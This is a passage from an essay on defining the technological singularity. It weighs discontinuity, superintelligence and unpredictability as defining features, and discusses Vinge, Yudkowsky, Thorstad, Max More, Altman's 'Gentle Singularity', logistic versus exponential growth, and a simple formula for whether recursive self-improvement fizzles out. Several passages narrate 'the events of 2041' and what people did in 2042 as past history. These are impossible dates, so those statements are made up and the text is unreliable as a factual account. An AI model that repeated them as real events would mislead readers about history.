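Discontinuity also depends on the observer, but through the choice of quantity and timescale. Chaisson, who thinks in billions of years, may see a small step where the nurse sees the end of her profession. If they agree to look at employment over ten years, they will get the same answer, whatever either of them expected. This holds for a change of regime, but not for a trend discontinuity, which researchers measure against a forecast. Anyone who defines the singularity by discontinuity should therefore specify a change of regime. Otherwise unpredictability will become part of the definition again, as it did with Eden.

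A definition should also leave open the things we want to find out. If the singularity is unpredictable by definition, the answer to "Can we predict anything about the world after the singularity?" is "no" before anyone has looked at the evidence, and a successful forecast would show only that the event was not a singularity. Yudkowsky made a related complaint about an old Extropian FAQ that defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. He asked why that moment was interesting apart from the definition, since a thesis needs premises and a conclusion.

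Defining the singularity by discontinuity closes a question in the same way, because any feature we put into a definition stops being something we can discover about the thing defined. Max More expected superintelligence to bring only gradual effects. Under this definition he can't say that the singularity will be gradual, only that there will be superintelligence and no singularity, which is what he said. But we can use a word sooner if its definition rests on easier questions. In 2042 people could name what had just happened to them and then ask how well anyone had foreseen it. If the name depended on foresight, they would have to answer that harder question first.

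Thorstad's singularity requires sustained and accelerating growth in machine intelligence, so whether it will happen is an open question. He can grant for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and still deny that there will be a singularity. He calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. He then points to research that gets harder as it goes on. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. A critic can reply with other evidence, but none of this evidence would matter if the question were whether people could forecast the result.

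Finally, the definition should cover the cases that people have in mind. Discontinuity alone is too broad, since it includes asteroid impacts and the invention of farming. Superintelligence alone would include a machine that only proved theorems about knots and left everyone's life unchanged. Unpredictability is also too broad, since it would include the fall of four empires within nine years of June 1914, which hardly anyone foresaw at the time. It is too narrow as well, because it excludes the events of 2041, which most people who lived through them would surely call a singularity.

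Discontinuity and superintelligence work well together in a definition. The singularity would be a break in human affairs caused by minds more capable than human ones. "Minds" is better than "machines" because Vinge's routes to the singularity included biological improvement of the brain, which Wood's definition leaves out. The combined definition fits most of what the people in the second table are discussing, and it excludes digital photography. It doesn't require acceleration, so a superintelligence that transformed the world at a steady pace would count.

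### What Vinge would lose

A serious objection to this choice is that it credits Vinge with discovering very little. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, von Neumann had spoken of an end to human affairs as we know them, and the historian Henry Adams had written about a law of acceleration in 1904. Vinge added the observation that a novelist who took superhuman minds seriously could not write the next chapter. Yudkowsky, who belongs to a rival school, says this unpredictability is the original meaning of the term.

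Vinge's observation is also about how well writers can imagine future characters, which employment figures don't capture. Railways transformed the 19th century, but a writer in 1830 who foresaw them could still have guessed that passengers would flirt, quarrel and worry about their luggage. In a story set after the arrival of superintelligence, the characters who decide what happens may be unlike anybody the writer has met. If we define the singularity as a large break with a certain cause, we may forget this difference from earlier breaks, which is what makes the singularity hard to think about.

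Unpredictability can also be a matter of degree. An article on Science 2.0, a site for science blogs, distinguishes an "infinite" singularity from a "horizon" singularity, a threshold after which further development is somehow "fundamentally more unpredictable than future usually is". This version could still fit the 2041 case. If good forecasters usually get 95 out of 100 such questions right a year ahead, 84 is a clear drop, even though most of the forecasts were right. We could test for the drop by comparing scores on similar questions before and after the event.

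But we would then have to say how large a drop is enough, and why a war that caused the same drop would not be a singularity. The word "fundamentally" presumably excludes wars. To explain that word, we would probably have to mention the new minds, and the definition would then depend mostly on them.

We can recognise Vinge's point about unpredictability without defining the singularity by it. That point already has its own name, the event horizon thesis. If we keep it out of the definition, it is a claim about the singularity that people can test against evidence, rather than one that is true by definition. Vinge's 1993 essay is compatible with this approach. In its opening pages, Vinge compares the coming change to the appearance of human beings and gives its cause as the creation of minds that surpass ours. He identifies the event by its size and cause, and introduces the image of an opaque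 wall only later.

### Should the word go?

Sandberg mentions critics who would avoid the term altogether. One argument for doing so rests on three possible readings of "singularity". If the word has its literal mathematical sense, it refers to a feature of equations that probably never occurs in nature. If it is a metaphor for a technological upheaval, the evidence doesn't support the prediction that one is coming. If it is neither, talk of the singularity is meaningless. In each case, according to this argument, researchers should drop the concept and work on real problems.

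Few people hold the literal view, so most of the weight falls on the metaphor. Here the argument is that believers rely on exponential growth in computing, while the same data also fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped path of a quantity that levels off at a ceiling. A logistic quantity x with a ceiling L grows at the rate

x' = kx(1 − x/L)

When x is far below L, the part in brackets is very close to 1, and the curve looks just like the exponential x' = kx. We therefore can't tell from the data which curve we are on. Since growth in nature always levels off, we should expect the logistic one.

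The point about the data is correct, but it favours one side less than it seems to. Suppose a quantity is 1 today and would double every two years if it had no ceiling. After 40 years it would reach just over a million with no ceiling, about 510,000 with a ceiling of a million, and just under 10 with a ceiling of 10. The first two futures are about equally strange, although one curve is exponential and the other logistic. A singularity requires only that growth continue for long enough. Whether it does depends on the height of the ceiling, which we can't determine from early data.

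Thorstad makes better use of levelling off. He takes the slowing of population growth as a warning that people who predict sustained growth in machine intelligence need strong evidence that it will continue far enough. This is a reason to doubt that a singularity will happen, but not to give up the concept. We still use the concept of life, even though we have no evidence that settles whether anything lives in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa.

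The metaphor also doesn't depend on the growth curves. By Good's reasoning, machines that design better machines could cause a technological upheaval even if computing power had never grown exponentially. The trilemma treats the best-known argument for a singularity as if it were part of the word's meaning.

There is still a practical reason to use other words, as Bostrom eventually did. An author who writes "superintelligence" or "prediction horizon" doesn't have to explain which of the fifteen meanings of "singularity" she intends.

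### The word in 2025 and 2026

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that we are already past the event horizon and that the takeoff has started. By "event horizon" he seems to mean a point of no return, because he goes on to make forecasts. He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026 and robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027. He thought the 2030s would be wildly different from any earlier time, but that people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also described progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead of us and flat behind. Altman's singularity is a very large but gradual change, and much of it is foreseeable.

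Philosophers have used the word in other ways. Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, writes that the academic literature understands the singularity as a hypothetical scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable. Control is not one of the features compared in the tables, although Thorstad's definition comes close to it. It also differs from predictability, since we can predict tides without being able to control them.

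Ugar (2025), in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, treats the singularity and the intelligence explosion as the same idea, that superintelligent technologies will emerge. He thinks the discussion is hype that distracts ethicists from present problems such as algorithmic bias. Horgan, in *The Singularity Cult*, a post about a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, says that Altman, Elon Musk and several other very rich men are now into "some version of the Singularity". Horgan uses the word here more for an outlook, which can be vague, than for an event. Neither Ugar's description nor Harillo Pla's includes a limit on prediction.

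It is harder to say whether researchers now prefer "intelligence explosion" or "recursive self-improvement" to "singularity". A few publications can't establish a general preference, and Ugar's title uses "singularity" alongside one of its supposed replacements. The terms also refer to different things. In Thorstad's account of the hypothesis, machines first gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, which is recursive self-improvement. If the improvements accelerate, the result is an intelligence explosion. The singularity is the break in human history that follows.

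Someone studying AI systems has good reason to use the narrower terms, because she can investigate them before any break occurs. Yudkowsky says that an intelligence explosion takes off if each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is m and m is less than 1, a single improvement leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

improvements, counting itself. That is 2 if m is 0.5 and 10 if m is 0.9. Self-improvement would be real in both cases, and it would fizzle out. Above 1 it continues until something outside the formula stops it. A researcher could try to estimate m from the record of one laboratory, without knowing whether human affairs will change or whether anyone will see it coming.

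More also separates the ideas. A reader of More's newsletter quotes him as asking whether we can "maintain AC but avoid IE and a PH". The initials evidently stand for accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. He treats the horizon as something that technological progress might cause and that people might be able to prevent.
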